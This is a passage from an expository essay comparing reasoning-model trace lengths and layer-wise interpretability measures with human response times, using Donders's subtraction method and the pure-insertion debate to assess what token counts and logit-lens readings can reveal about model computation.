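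Arthur collected responses from 120 people on 160 such items, with each person answering 40. Item length alone correlated with response time at 0.67, presumably mostly because people have to read the item. After Arthur corrected for length, the correlations between response time and trace length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that training for reasoning produces the correlation.

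People and models also found the same items hard. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong.

Davidson used a task with no correct answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs. The choice is easy if one post contains a much more offensive slur than the other, but if both contain the same slur, the reader has to consider the context. When the slurs were the same, people took 31 percent longer and the models wrote between 51 and 306 percent more tokens.

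This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because a deliberate change in the question lengthened both. It does not rule out a learned habit of writing more about close comparisons. Davidson accepts this but points out that trace length would still indicate which decisions are difficult.

For individual decisions, the correlation between one person's response time and a model's trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson sorted the pairs into 28 groups by the types of slur they contained and averaged within each group, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Each average covered nearly a thousand decisions.

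The correspondence seems to fail when people and models find different things difficult. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used made-up Italian words in *Pseudowords as probes*. People interpret such words through faint associations between groups of letters and meanings. In one experiment, participants decided whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to the Italian word for alcoholism. In another, the target was made up and the two options were real words. Each experiment had 60 people and 50 items.

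DeepSeek-R1's token counts did not correlate with human response times in either experiment. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the correlation was significant in one of the four combinations of experiment and prompt, at 0.28. o4-mini also produced more tokens on items that divided people more evenly, but only in the second experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no general correspondence on this kind of task.

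With 50 items, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time, so these results don't exclude a weak relationship. OpenAI may also have rounded the o4-mini counts, which would add noise to short traces. But the models also agreed poorly with people about the answers, especially when both options were made up. If a model doesn't use the cues that make an item easy or hard for people, there is little reason to expect the length of its traces to follow people's response times.

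### Longer failures

A person stuck on a problem may give up, while a model may keep writing. Comparisons between problems can miss this difference, because people and models may both still spend longer on hard problems on average. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) therefore reanalyzed public data, including the models' traces from the original study, to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

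On the grid puzzles, successful human attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed ones, while successful model traces were roughly a third shorter than failed ones. The estimated differences were in the same directions on intuitive reasoning problems, although the human one was not statistically significant on its own.

On relational reasoning problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the two groups separately. When Wang analyzed them together on the 58 problems they shared, successful attempts were still longer for people but shorter for models. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so the reversal is much less certain than it is on the grid puzzles.

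Among people's failed attempts at the grid puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people apparently gave up early, and others worked for a long time and still got it wrong. On the same puzzles, the models' failed traces contained more hedging, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, they contained more repeated phrases. The models therefore used at least some of the additional tokens to revisit earlier reasoning.

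The data contain only one trace per model for each problem, so Wang's comparison on "the same problem" was between different models, after allowing for how much each one usually writes. It shows only that models that failed a puzzle tended to write more than models that solved it. Repeated runs would be needed to establish whether a single model writes more when it fails. The human comparison has a similar weakness, because the data don't identify the participants, and people who work slowly may just be more careful.

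Other studies also find that wrong answers tend to be slower or have longer traces, but the size of the difference varies. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which used multiple-choice questions in oral and maxillofacial surgery, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 seconds when it was right. The two groups overlapped considerably, with the middle half of the wrong answers taking 1.8 to 4.5 seconds and the middle half of the right ones taking 1.5 to 3.4 seconds. *How AI agents search* reports that search agents' correct answers usually had shorter traces, but the differences were generally small and some agents did not show them.

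### What one trace can show

One way to compare these correlations is to calculate how often, for two questions picked at random, the one with the longer trace also takes people longer. If both measures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this percentage can be calculated from the correlation. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Longer trace, longer human time |
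|---|---|---|
| Single human decisions about posts (Davidson) | 0.15–0.19 | 55–56% |
| Average human time per item, abduction (Arthur) | 0.23–0.55 | 57–69% |
| Average human time per problem, seven tasks (de Varda and colleagues) | 0.57 | 69% |
| Averages for groups of posts (Davidson) | 0.85–0.93 | 82–88% |
| Averages for whole tasks (de Varda and colleagues) | 0.97 | 92% |

The first row makes the models look slightly worse than they are, since much of the noise must come from the people. One person may read slowly or look away from the screen, and averaging over many people removes most of this noise.

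Some of the noise comes from the models, though. Arthur ran three of them repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averaged the trace lengths for each item. The correlation with human response time rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b, from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, and only slightly for DeepSeek-R1. If the length of a single trace is the average length plus random variation, these increases imply that nearly half of the variation in single-trace length was random for the first two models, and about a fifth for DeepSeek-R1. This estimate is rough because the single runs used a different randomness setting from the repeated ones. The correlation settled after between 8 and 19 runs.

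A long trace shows that the model generated a lot of text, and so could have carried out many dependent steps. It is weak evidence that the question was hard, but can be better evidence that the answer is wrong. On the grid puzzles, for the four models with the most data, a randomly chosen trace with a wrong answer would be longer than one with a right answer about 85 to 99 percent of the time, again assuming bell curves. The same inference would often fail on the surgery questions, so an observer would have to know how the model behaves on the type of question being asked.

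A short trace is harder to interpret, because the question may have been easy or the model may have done the work inside its forward passes. Carlon and colleagues point out that a shorter trace may also show only that the model stopped sooner, so they compare runs of the same question at matched points in the reasoning. Stopping sooner is not necessarily bad, since *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 has a "sweet spot" of reasoning length.

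Comparing token counts between models requires even more care. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* treats the number of reasoning tokens relative to the solution as a property of the model, like its accuracy or price. A 400-token trace may be long for one model and short for another, so the useful baseline is the same model's usual length on similar questions.

Averages are good enough for some purposes. Davidson suggests using trace length to decide which moderation cases people should review first, and this can work even with many cases misplaced, if the difficult types of post generally come near the top. But if someone suspects that a particular answer involved unreported reasoning, running the question another 20 times would show only how long the model's traces usually are, and perhaps that this one was unusually long, not what the model did with the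 additional tokens.

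## Pure insertion: whether an added step leaves the other steps unchanged

An observer could use Donders's method to estimate how much of a reasoning trace went on a particular step, by subtracting the tokens for a task without the step from the tokens for a task with it. The estimate depends on the assumption of pure insertion, that the added step leaves the others unchanged. Psychologists soon began to doubt this assumption, and their reasons apply to models too.

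### The choice between responding and staying silent

The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt disputed Donders's view that subjects made no choice when they had to answer only one of several stimuli. He argued that they still had to choose between answering and staying silent. If Wundt was right, Donders's estimate of recognition time was too high because it included this choice, and his estimate of choice time was too low because he had subtracted the time for a task that already involved choosing.

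*Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) describes Wundt's alternative, the D-reaction, in which the subject gives the same response to any of several stimuli, but only after identifying the one presented. This removes the choice between responses, but the experimenter has to trust the subject's own sense of when recognition happened. A subject who responds too early in Donders's task will sometimes respond to the wrong syllable, whereas in Wundt's task every response is correct, however early it comes.

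Over a century later, Smid, Fiedler and Heinze (2000), in *An Electrophysiological Study of the Insertion of Overt Response Choice*, looked at the separate steps by recording electrical activity from the brain and muscles. They started with a task in which people either responded or did nothing, like Donders's one-stimulus task, and then added a choice between two responses. People took the same time to identify the stimulus in both versions, which supports Donders's assumption that this step, among others, would stay the same.

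Adding the choice changed other steps. People's muscles were less prepared before the stimulus appeared, preparing the response took much longer, and the process that holds back a response when none is due became weaker. Selecting the response, which the comparison should have isolated, took only slightly longer. If the same is true of Donders's syllables, most of the 36 ms that he assigned to choice was preparation, which the subject could do in advance when the only possible answer was "ki". Smid and colleagues concluded that pure insertion of a choice seems impossible, because the choice between responding and not responding is always already present.

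*An ERP study of cognitive architecture and the insertion of mental processes* (2011) reports a signal over the supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare movements, that develops in the choice task but is absent when people only have to decide whether to respond. The choice task therefore seems to contain an additional process, as Donders supposed, even though the insertion was not pure.

### How an instruction changes the baseline

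Oswald Külpe, who had trained under Wundt, raised a more general objection, which the psychologists around him at Würzburg developed. They argued that a new instruction changes the whole task instead of just adding a step to it. Someone who has to tell two colours apart prepares differently and attends to different things from someone who only has to react to a light.

Ludwig Lange, working in Wundt's laboratory in 1886 and 1887, had already found that instructions could greatly affect even the simplest reaction. He asked people to react to a sound while attending either to the sound or to the movement they were about to make. According to Titchener's 1895 review, three practised people averaged 123 to 137 ms when they attended to the movement and 223 to 230 ms when they attended to the sound. The difference of about 100 ms is larger than the 75 ms Donders had estimated for recognition and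 choice together.

This matters for subtraction because the simple reaction is the baseline. One of Lange's subjects took 125 ms when attending to the movement and 223 ms when attending to the sound. If the same person took 250 ms on a harder task, the added steps would appear to take 125 ms with the first baseline and 27 ms with the second. Psychologists disagreed on which to use. William James recommended attending to the movement, which gave the shortest and most constant times, while Wundt preferred attending to the stimulus.

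Some investigators could not reproduce Lange's result. James McKeen Cattell found no difference in two people who reacted to sounds, and one person who reacted to electric shocks was 80 ms slower when attending to the movement. Titchener counted six investigators for Lange and four more or less against him. He found reasons to discount all four, such as too little practice or, in Cattell's own case, so much practice that the reaction had become automatic. He concluded that the difference was real but that only people with a suitable disposition showed it. In his own experiments with light, he reported results from three people and left out seven whose reactions were not constant enough.

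Leaving people out in this way probably made the effect look more general than it was. But the disagreement is a problem for subtraction whichever side was right, because the experimenter cannot assume that the baseline will cancel out if an instruction can shift it by 100 ms in some people, not at all in others, and in the opposite direction in at least one. Meyer and colleagues date the main criticism of the subtraction method, and a decline in reaction-time research, to the first half of the twentieth century.

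### Checking the steps that should stay the same

When interest in the method later revived, researchers looked for direct tests of pure insertion. If an insertion is pure, the final movement should be the same in the short task and the long one. Ulrich, Mattes and Miller (1999), in *Donders's assumption of pure insertion*, tested this by measuring response force, or how hard people press. *Unequal motor durations under simple-, go/no-go, and choice-RT tasks* (2011) used the time from the first sign in the brain that a particular hand is about to move to the response itself. This time differed across Donders's three kinds of task, although one would have expected the movement to be the part most likely to stay the same and cancel out in his subtraction.

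An experimenter who has only response times can still do better than compare two averages. Ashby, in *On the Role of Pure Insertion and Selective Influence in Reaction Time*, noted that rigorous tests of pure insertion were scarce and proposed tests that use the whole distribution of response times. They assume that the duration of the inserted step follows an exponential distribution, so that a step still in progress is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has already taken. If the step is also independent of the rest of the task, it follows that

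f₂(t) = λ × (F₁(t) − F₂(t))

Here F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the fractions of responses that have arrived by time t in the short and long tasks, f₂(t) is the rate at which responses arrive in the long task at time t, and λ is the rate at which the inserted step finishes. F₁(t) − F₂(t) is the fraction of trials in which everything except the inserted step is complete. Only these trials can finish at time t, and they do so at rate λ.

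The experimenter can therefore estimate λ separately at 250 ms, 300 ms, 350 ms and so on. If the estimates differ by more than chance would allow, at least one assumption is wrong, but the test does not show which. For example, the insertion could be pure but the added step's duration might not be exponentially distributed.

### The same assumption in brain imaging

Brain imaging studies that use the subtraction method face the same problem. A researcher who wants to find where the brain retrieves names can scan people while they recognize objects, scan them again while they recognize and name objects, and subtract the first scan from the second. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Karl Friston and colleagues argued that pure insertion does not hold for the way the brain carries out mental processes.

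Their alternative was a factorial design, which includes every combination of the processes of interest. Imagine a brain area with these levels of activity, in arbitrary units:

| | No name to retrieve | Name to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| No object to recognize | 10 | 10 |
| Object to recognize | 14 | 17 |

Subtracting along the bottom row suggests that retrieving a name adds 3 units in this area, but subtracting along the top row suggests that it adds nothing. Under pure insertion the two estimates would be equal. Statisticians call the difference between them an interaction, and it measures how far the assumption fails. The usual subtraction uses only one row, so it cannot detect the interaction.

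The numbers are invented, but *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* reports the same pattern in part of the temporal lobe. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the area, but it strongly changed how the area responded to objects.

Friston's *Imaging neuroscience* gives an example closer to Külpe's objection. People watched moving dots and, on alternate presentations, were also told to look for changes in speed. The speed never changed, so only the instruction differed. Activity in a motion-sensitive area rose more steeply with activity in earlier visual areas when people were looking for a change, so the instruction had altered how one part of the system responded to another.

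Researchers kept using cognitive subtraction anyway. Seventeen years after Friston and colleagues questioned the assumption behind it, the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack called that assumption false in a 2013 announcement from Case Western Reserve University and said that "few researchers have even thought to question it".

### Pairs of questions given to language models

Adding a question to a prompt can change how a language model handles the rest of it. The model can draw on the whole prompt in every forward pass that produces the trace, so the added question can affect its reasoning from the first token. The model may also have learned in training to write differently for prompts that look like a list of exercises. If Külpe's objection carries over to language models, the difference in token count between two prompts will be unstable or the wrong size, and sometimes negative.

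Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested something very close to this. They define a model's reasoning compute on a question, C, as the average number of reasoning tokens it writes for that question. They propose that for two independent questions an ideal model should satisfy

C(both questions) ≈ C(first question) + C(second question)

They call this property compositionality, but additivity is a plainer name. Moving one term to the other side gives

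C(both questions) − C(first question) ≈ C(second question)

which is Donders's subtraction. Unlike Donders, Zhang and colleagues could check the result, because they could give the model the second question alone.

The researchers define two questions as independent if the shortest solution to the pair is as long as the two separate shortest solutions combined. Finding the shortest solution is usually impractical, so they paired questions from different branches of mathematics, reasoning that these share no concepts. They made 250 pairs from a standard set of 500 problems, using each problem once, and prompted the models to answer the two questions in order. Each model answered each question on its own eight times and each pair eight times, with a limit of 20,480 tokens per response.

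To score a model, they took the absolute difference between the two sides of the first formula, averaged it over the 250 pairs, and divided by the average of the right-hand side. A perfectly additive model would score 0. The last column of the table gives the same error as a share of one average question, which is what the subtraction is meant to measure. This share is about twice the score because one question makes up about half of the average sum.

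| Model | Normalized deviation | Average error as a share of one question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | 0.322 | 64% |
| AdaptThink-7B | 0.327 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.337 | 67% |
| Thinkless-1.5B | 0.339 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.343 | 69% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 0.354 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.368 | 74% |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | 0.392 | 78% |
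| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 0.411 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.423 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.528 | 106% |

If the second question takes 2,000 tokens alone, a 70 percent error means subtraction is off by about 1,400 tokens. Larger models did not reliably have smaller errors. In most cases the trace for the pair was shorter than the two separate traces combined, so subtraction usually underestimates how many tokens the added question takes alone. The Gemini figure is less certain than the others because Google's interface returns summaries of the reasoning instead of the full trace.

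Some of the deviation must be noise, because the score uses absolute differences and random errors cannot cancel. If trace length typically varied by 40 percent from run to run, a model whose true averages added up perfectly would still score about 0.14 with eight runs per question. The scores in the table are well above that, and random variation would not make the pairs so consistently shorter. The token limit, which was the same for pairs and single questions, could shorten the pairs, but only those with very long traces.

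Wording does not seem to explain the result either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three models with longer instructions, and again with the single questions formatted like the pairs. The two larger models' scores changed by less than 0.01, while the smallest model's score ranged from 0.478 to 0.535. With pairs of common-sense questions instead of mathematics, all three models scored close to 0.48. Filler such as "Wait, hold on" and repeated sentences made up only 7 to 14 percent of the tokens in the two models they checked.

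The same models did well on a weaker test. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 problems that each repeat an operation, such as updating a matrix, between 1 and 30 times, and checked whether traces got longer with more repetitions. The rank correlation between repetitions and trace length, averaged over the 40 problems, was between 0.875 and 0.995. So trace length can rank tasks almost correctly even when the differences in length, which subtraction depends on, are badly wrong.

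### Steps that take less than no time

The clearest failure is a negative duration. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,197 reasoning tokens on average for a squaring question. When the question asked it to compute a sum and then square the result, it wrote 817. Subtraction gives the cost of the summing step as

817 − 1,197 = −380 tokens

A step can't take fewer than zero tokens, so the model must have done the squaring differently in the two cases. It was also right more often on the longer question, 50 percent of the time compared with 38 percent. These percentages would fit four and three correct answers out of eight, so the difference may be a single response.

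This example is an illustration, not one of the 250 pairs. The 11 models include four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but not DeepSeek-R1 itself. The example's two steps are also not independent, because the squaring uses the result of the sum. That makes the example closer to Donders's tasks than the pairs are, since his steps were also parts of a single task.

An observer who gets a negative result at least knows that something is wrong. If the combined question had taken 1,577 tokens, the subtraction would have given a plausible 380 tokens for the sum, and the observer could not have told from the two numbers whether the squaring had changed.

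In a second example, accuracy fell along with the token count. The 1.5-billion-weight model answered a question about choosing cookies in 2,177 tokens and a question about dividing polynomials in 3,547, and it got both right every time. Given the two together, it used 732 tokens and was right a quarter of the time. Subtracting the cookie question's tokens from the combined total leaves −1,445 tokens for the polynomial question.

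In the trace that Zhang and colleagues print, the model solved the cookie problem correctly. For the polynomial, it then had to add eleven numbers. It wrote them in a row and went straight to a total of −1, but the correct total is −10. After further training, the same model added the numbers one at a time and got −10. The short trace therefore left out intermediate steps that the model needed to write down, rather than being a more efficient version of the long one.

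### Training a model to add up

Zhang and colleagues then trained four of the models to be more additive. A larger model answered each question and each pair of questions eight times. From the correct answers, the researchers chose one trace for each question and one for the pair, so that the pair's trace was as close as possible in length to the other two combined. They trained the four models on about 3,900 such examples.

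The 1.5-billion-weight model's score fell from 0.528 to 0.314, and the 8-billion-weight model's fell from 0.423 to 0.328. The model that supplied the training examples scored 0.368, so both ended up more additive than that model. This suggests that the selection of traces mattered, not only the imitation of a better model. But a score of 0.314 means an average error of about 63 percent of one question, and training only brought the worst model level with the best of the untrained ones.

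The case that a model trained in this way is a fairer subject for subtraction, and not only a tidier one, rests on accuracy. The training raised average accuracy on six sets of problems by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 for training on randomly chosen correct traces from the same teacher. On the cookie and polynomial pair, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25 to 87.5 percent, and its traces grew from 732 to 4,300 tokens. The model seems to have stopped cutting short its work on the second question, which would remove a source of error from the subtraction.

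However, the researchers selected the training examples by the same quantity they later measured, so a model could learn to write traces whose lengths add up without doing the underlying work additively. Training and testing also used only pairs of mathematics questions, so it is unclear whether the improvement would extend to three questions, or to a new step in the middle of a calculation. Titchener's choice of subjects raises a similar worry, because people who can react consistently under two instructions are easier to study but may not tell us much about everyone else.

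On balance, the trained model is probably a somewhat fairer test subject for questions like those in its training, but results from it are no evidence about the untrained model. Retraining therefore doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what a deployed model did, because measurements on a retrained copy would apply only to the copy.

### Controls for a defensible subtraction

An observer who still wants to subtract should first match the prompts, for example by including both questions in every prompt and changing only the instruction about which to answer. The prompts then have nearly the same length and content, so the mere presence of the second question cannot explain a difference in token counts. Külpe's objection still applies to the instruction, because it differs between prompts.

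The visible output should also match across conditions. If a model has to explain two answers in one condition and only one in the other, the response time will include the extra explanation. Asking for only the final answers in a fixed format avoids this, and the model can give a dummy answer to a question it is told to ignore. Researchers should also check the visible text for reasoning. On some programming questions, the 1.5-billion-weight model produced an empty trace and then reasoned step by step in its answer, so counting only its reasoning tokens would have missed that work.

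A single baseline is not enough, for the reason Friston and colleagues gave. With four conditions (neither question, only the first, only the second, and both), the observer can estimate in two ways how many tokens the second question adds. The "neither" condition should use almost no tokens, and if it is ignored, the two estimates for the polynomial question are 3,547 and −1,445. These are too far apart for either to be used as the number of tokens a step adds. Problems that repeat an operation provide further baselines, since each additional repetition should add about the same number of tokens. A rank correlation does not test this, so the observer would have to compare the sizes of the increases.

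Researchers need to check accuracy in every condition, because a model that gives up on part of a task can appear to have done that part quickly. Comparing only correct responses helps, but it may also select the easier runs, so using questions that the model nearly always gets right in all four conditions is better. The polynomial pair would have failed this check, with accuracies of 100, 100 and 25 percent. The sum and the square would also have failed, because DeepSeek-R1 got the squaring question wrong more than half the time.

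## Network depth as a measure of processing time

Subtracting token counts can reveal only the steps a model writes down. Work inside a forward pass doesn't change the token count or, in a standard model, the response time. But the layers run in a fixed order, so the layer number can measure time within the pass. Suppose a pass through 80 layers takes 20 ms. If the prediction for one token forms by layer 20 and the prediction for another only by layer 60, the second took about 10 ms longer to form, although each token comes out after the full 20 ms.

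Users cannot see this difference because reading the layers requires the model's internal values, which are available only with an open model or the provider's help. Layer numbers also show only the order in which the layers run, and do not show that the layers form separate stages.

### The logit lens

Between layers, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list:

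h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + update from layer ℓ

After the top layer, the model's output step turns the hidden state into a prediction. It rescales the numbers to a standard range, multiplies them by an output matrix W to get a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens applies the same output step to the hidden state from an earlier layer:

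p(ℓ) = softmax(Norm(h(ℓ)) × W)

Norm rescales the values and softmax converts them into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of predictions for the same token. A blogger introduced the technique in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the series moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction. This can work because each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so early and late layers often encode information in similar ways.

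### Springfield or Chicago

Asked for the capital of Illinois, some people think of Chicago, the largest city, before they arrive at Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for the same pattern across a model's layers. They gave each model the text "The capital of Illinois is" and calculated at every layer

Δ(ℓ) = log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago)

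using the first token of each name. Δ is positive where the layer favors the right answer and negative where it favors the wrong one. They derived two measures from it.

Time to decision is the layer from which Δ stays at zero or above all the way to the top. If the model ends up favoring the wrong answer, the time to decision is the total number of layers. (The printed formula picks the last layer that meets the condition, which would be the top layer for every correct answer, so the verbal description must be the intended one.)

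Change of mind is how far the wrong answer led at its strongest, minus any lead it still has at the end. If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer, then

change of mind = min(0, Δ at the top layer) − m

when m is negative, and zero otherwise. Here are three invented cases in a model with six layers:

| Δ at layers 1 to 6 | Time to decision | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, −1.0, −2.5, −0.5, 0.8, 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
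| 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 2.0, 2.2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5, −1.5, −2.0, −2.0, −1.8, −1.6 | 6 | 0.4 |

Hu and colleagues tested 18 open language models, with 124 million to 405 billion weights, and two open vision models. The tests covered six domains: naming capitals, choosing between two cities as the capital, classifying animals, inferring someone's gender when it goes against the stereotype for their job, judging syllogisms, and recognizing distorted pictures. The pictures had no tempting wrong answer, so the two measures cover only the five text domains.

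Only some items in each text domain had a tempting wrong answer. Of the 62 capitals, 42 were paired with the largest city, such as Chicago for Illinois, while the rest had an alternative that few people would consider, such as Marseilles for France. Time to decision was generally longer for items with a tempting answer. Change of mind was also greater for such items among the capitals and animals, but not among the gender and syllogism items.

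On capital-city questions with a tempting wrong answer, the smallest GPT-2 favored the wrong city in all its layers, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, favored the right one throughout. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favored the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later. On average, mid-sized models shifted the most between answers across layers, whether or not the question had a tempting wrong answer, and the largest models settled on an answer earliest.

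A low change-of-mind score can therefore come from a model that had the right answer all along or from one that never found it. Time to decision has a similar problem, since every wrong answer counts as the slowest possible decision. Smaller models may therefore seem slow partly because they are less accurate. Hu and colleagues excluded people's wrong answers when they analyzed human response times, but their definition of time to decision still assigns a time to the models' wrong answers.

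The researchers also tested whether measures taken across the model's layers could predict human behavior. In one experiment 56 people typed the capitals while the software logged every keystroke, and in another 41 people chose between two cities. For the animal task, the researchers used existing recordings of 108 people moving a mouse towards the category they chose. They first predicted response times, corrections and similar signs of hesitation from the model's final probabilities alone, then added a measure taken across the layers. This improved the predictions in many cases, although many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the human variation. The largest models were not always the best predictors, and on the animal task they were worse than smaller ones.

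This is useful evidence for the method because it shows that how a model reaches an answer can carry information that the answer's final probability does not. But the evidence concerns averages over items that are confusing for both people and models, so it does not show that a model whose answer switches from Chicago to Springfield at layer 25 has gone through the same process as a person who hesitates.

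### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

To calculate the time to decision, a researcher must know the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Most tokens in a reasoning trace have neither. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, therefore compared each layer's whole prediction with the model's own final prediction. Their distance measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

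D(ℓ) = H(average of p(ℓ) and p(L)) − ½H(p(ℓ)) − ½H(p(L))

L is the number of layers, and H is entropy, which increases as a prediction spreads its probability more evenly over tokens. D is measured in bits and is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

The settling depth of a token is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. If that layer lies at or beyond 85 percent of the network's depth, Chen and colleagues call the token a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio of a response is

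number of deep-thinking tokens / total number of tokens

In a model with 36 layers, such as gpt-oss-120b, 85 percent of the depth is 30.6, so a token counts as deep-thinking if it settles at layer 31 or later. If the five tokens in "7 × 8 = 56" settled at layers 12, 8, 20, 10 and 33, only the last would count, and the ratio would be 0.2. These layer numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example from Chen and colleagues, in which words such as "and" and "is" settled early and results after a plus or equals sign settled late. When the model repeated an answer it had already written, the answer tended to settle earlier.

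A threshold of 0.5 is fairly generous. If the final prediction is certain of one token, a middle layer comes within 0.5 once it gives that token a probability of about 30 percent, even if it gives the other 70 percent to a different token. Because the definition uses the smallest distance reached so far, it always picks the first layer that crosses the threshold, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a strict notion of settling. A prediction that comes close to the final one, moves away and returns would count as settled at its first approach, whereas the time to decision would be the layer where it returns.

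Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, sampling 25 responses to each question. For each of the 32 combinations of configuration and question set, they sorted the responses into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with average accuracy across the bins. The average correlation was 0.687. When they sorted by token count instead, it was −0.594, so longer responses were usually less accurate.

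The ratio is a better guide to correctness than response length or the model's confidence, but not by a wide margin. Shorter responses were associated with correct answers at an average correlation of 0.594, and a measure of confidence reached 0.605. Each correlation also rests on only five points, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and 12 of the 32 do. Two were negative, both on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition: −0.192 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Binning, like the averaging that Davidson and others used for trace length, removes most of the variation between single responses, so the result is weak evidence of how well the ratio predicts whether a single response is correct.

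Because the bins mix responses to different questions, the correlation may partly reflect easy questions having high ratios. A second experiment avoids this by comparing responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratio over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b at medium effort got 94.7 percent right with this method, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote among all 48 and 87.3 percent for a vote among the shortest half. The AIME has 30 questions, so the two-point gain over the full vote is less than one question. On the other three sets, the gain was less than one point. The main benefit was that the method used about half as many tokens. The experiment did not include a vote among a random half, which would have made the ratio's contribution easier to judge.

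### Accuracy and effort

Accuracy is not evidence of hidden reasoning, because a model may find a question easy, or do a lot of work and still get it wrong. The researchers could also read the trace that contained the deep-thinking tokens. If a model writes "7 × 8 =" and its prediction for the next token settles only in the late layers, it may well be doing the multiplication inside the forward pass, but the trace already shows that multiplication.

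The ratio is also a poor measure of total effort. Chen and colleagues show two responses to the same geometry problem. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, and the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent. That works out to about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong response and about 710 in the right one, so the response with the higher ratio had less than a fifth as many.

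Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b likewise made it more accurate but lowered its ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher settings the model spreads the work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. They acknowledge that the ratio may not be comparable between models, or between settings of one model. An observer could not tell from a low ratio alone whether the model had done little work or had written it out in small steps.

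The correlation with accuracy also depends on the choice of distance. With gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave correlations of 0.869 and 0.895 on two sets of problems, while the related Kullback–Leibler divergence gave −0.698 and 0.409. There may be good technical reasons to prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Chen and colleagues argue. But if changing the formula can reverse the sign of the correlation, the measure of effort needs some support other than accuracy.

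### Answers that the lens cannot read

A late settling depth may mean that the model computed the answer late, or that it represented the answer earlier in a form the output step cannot decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the second possibility is serious. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

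Even where its readings look sensible, the lens can be biased toward some words over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over many texts and comparing them with the model's average final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-weight model differed from those of a related 12-billion-weight model by 0.0068 bits.

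The cause seems to be that layers encode information somewhat differently, and the differences grow with the distance between layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by translating each layer's hidden state before decoding it:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = logit lens(A(ℓ) × h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Each layer has its own matrix A(ℓ) and list of constants b(ℓ). Researchers leave the model unchanged and train only the translators, so that the prediction from each layer comes as close as possible to the model's final one. They use the model's own output as the target because a translator trained to predict the correct next token could learn information that the model lacks.

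The tuned lens was much less biased and gave readable predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues checked that it relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, and removing these from the model's computation tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the tuned lens on the models that had one and got similar results.

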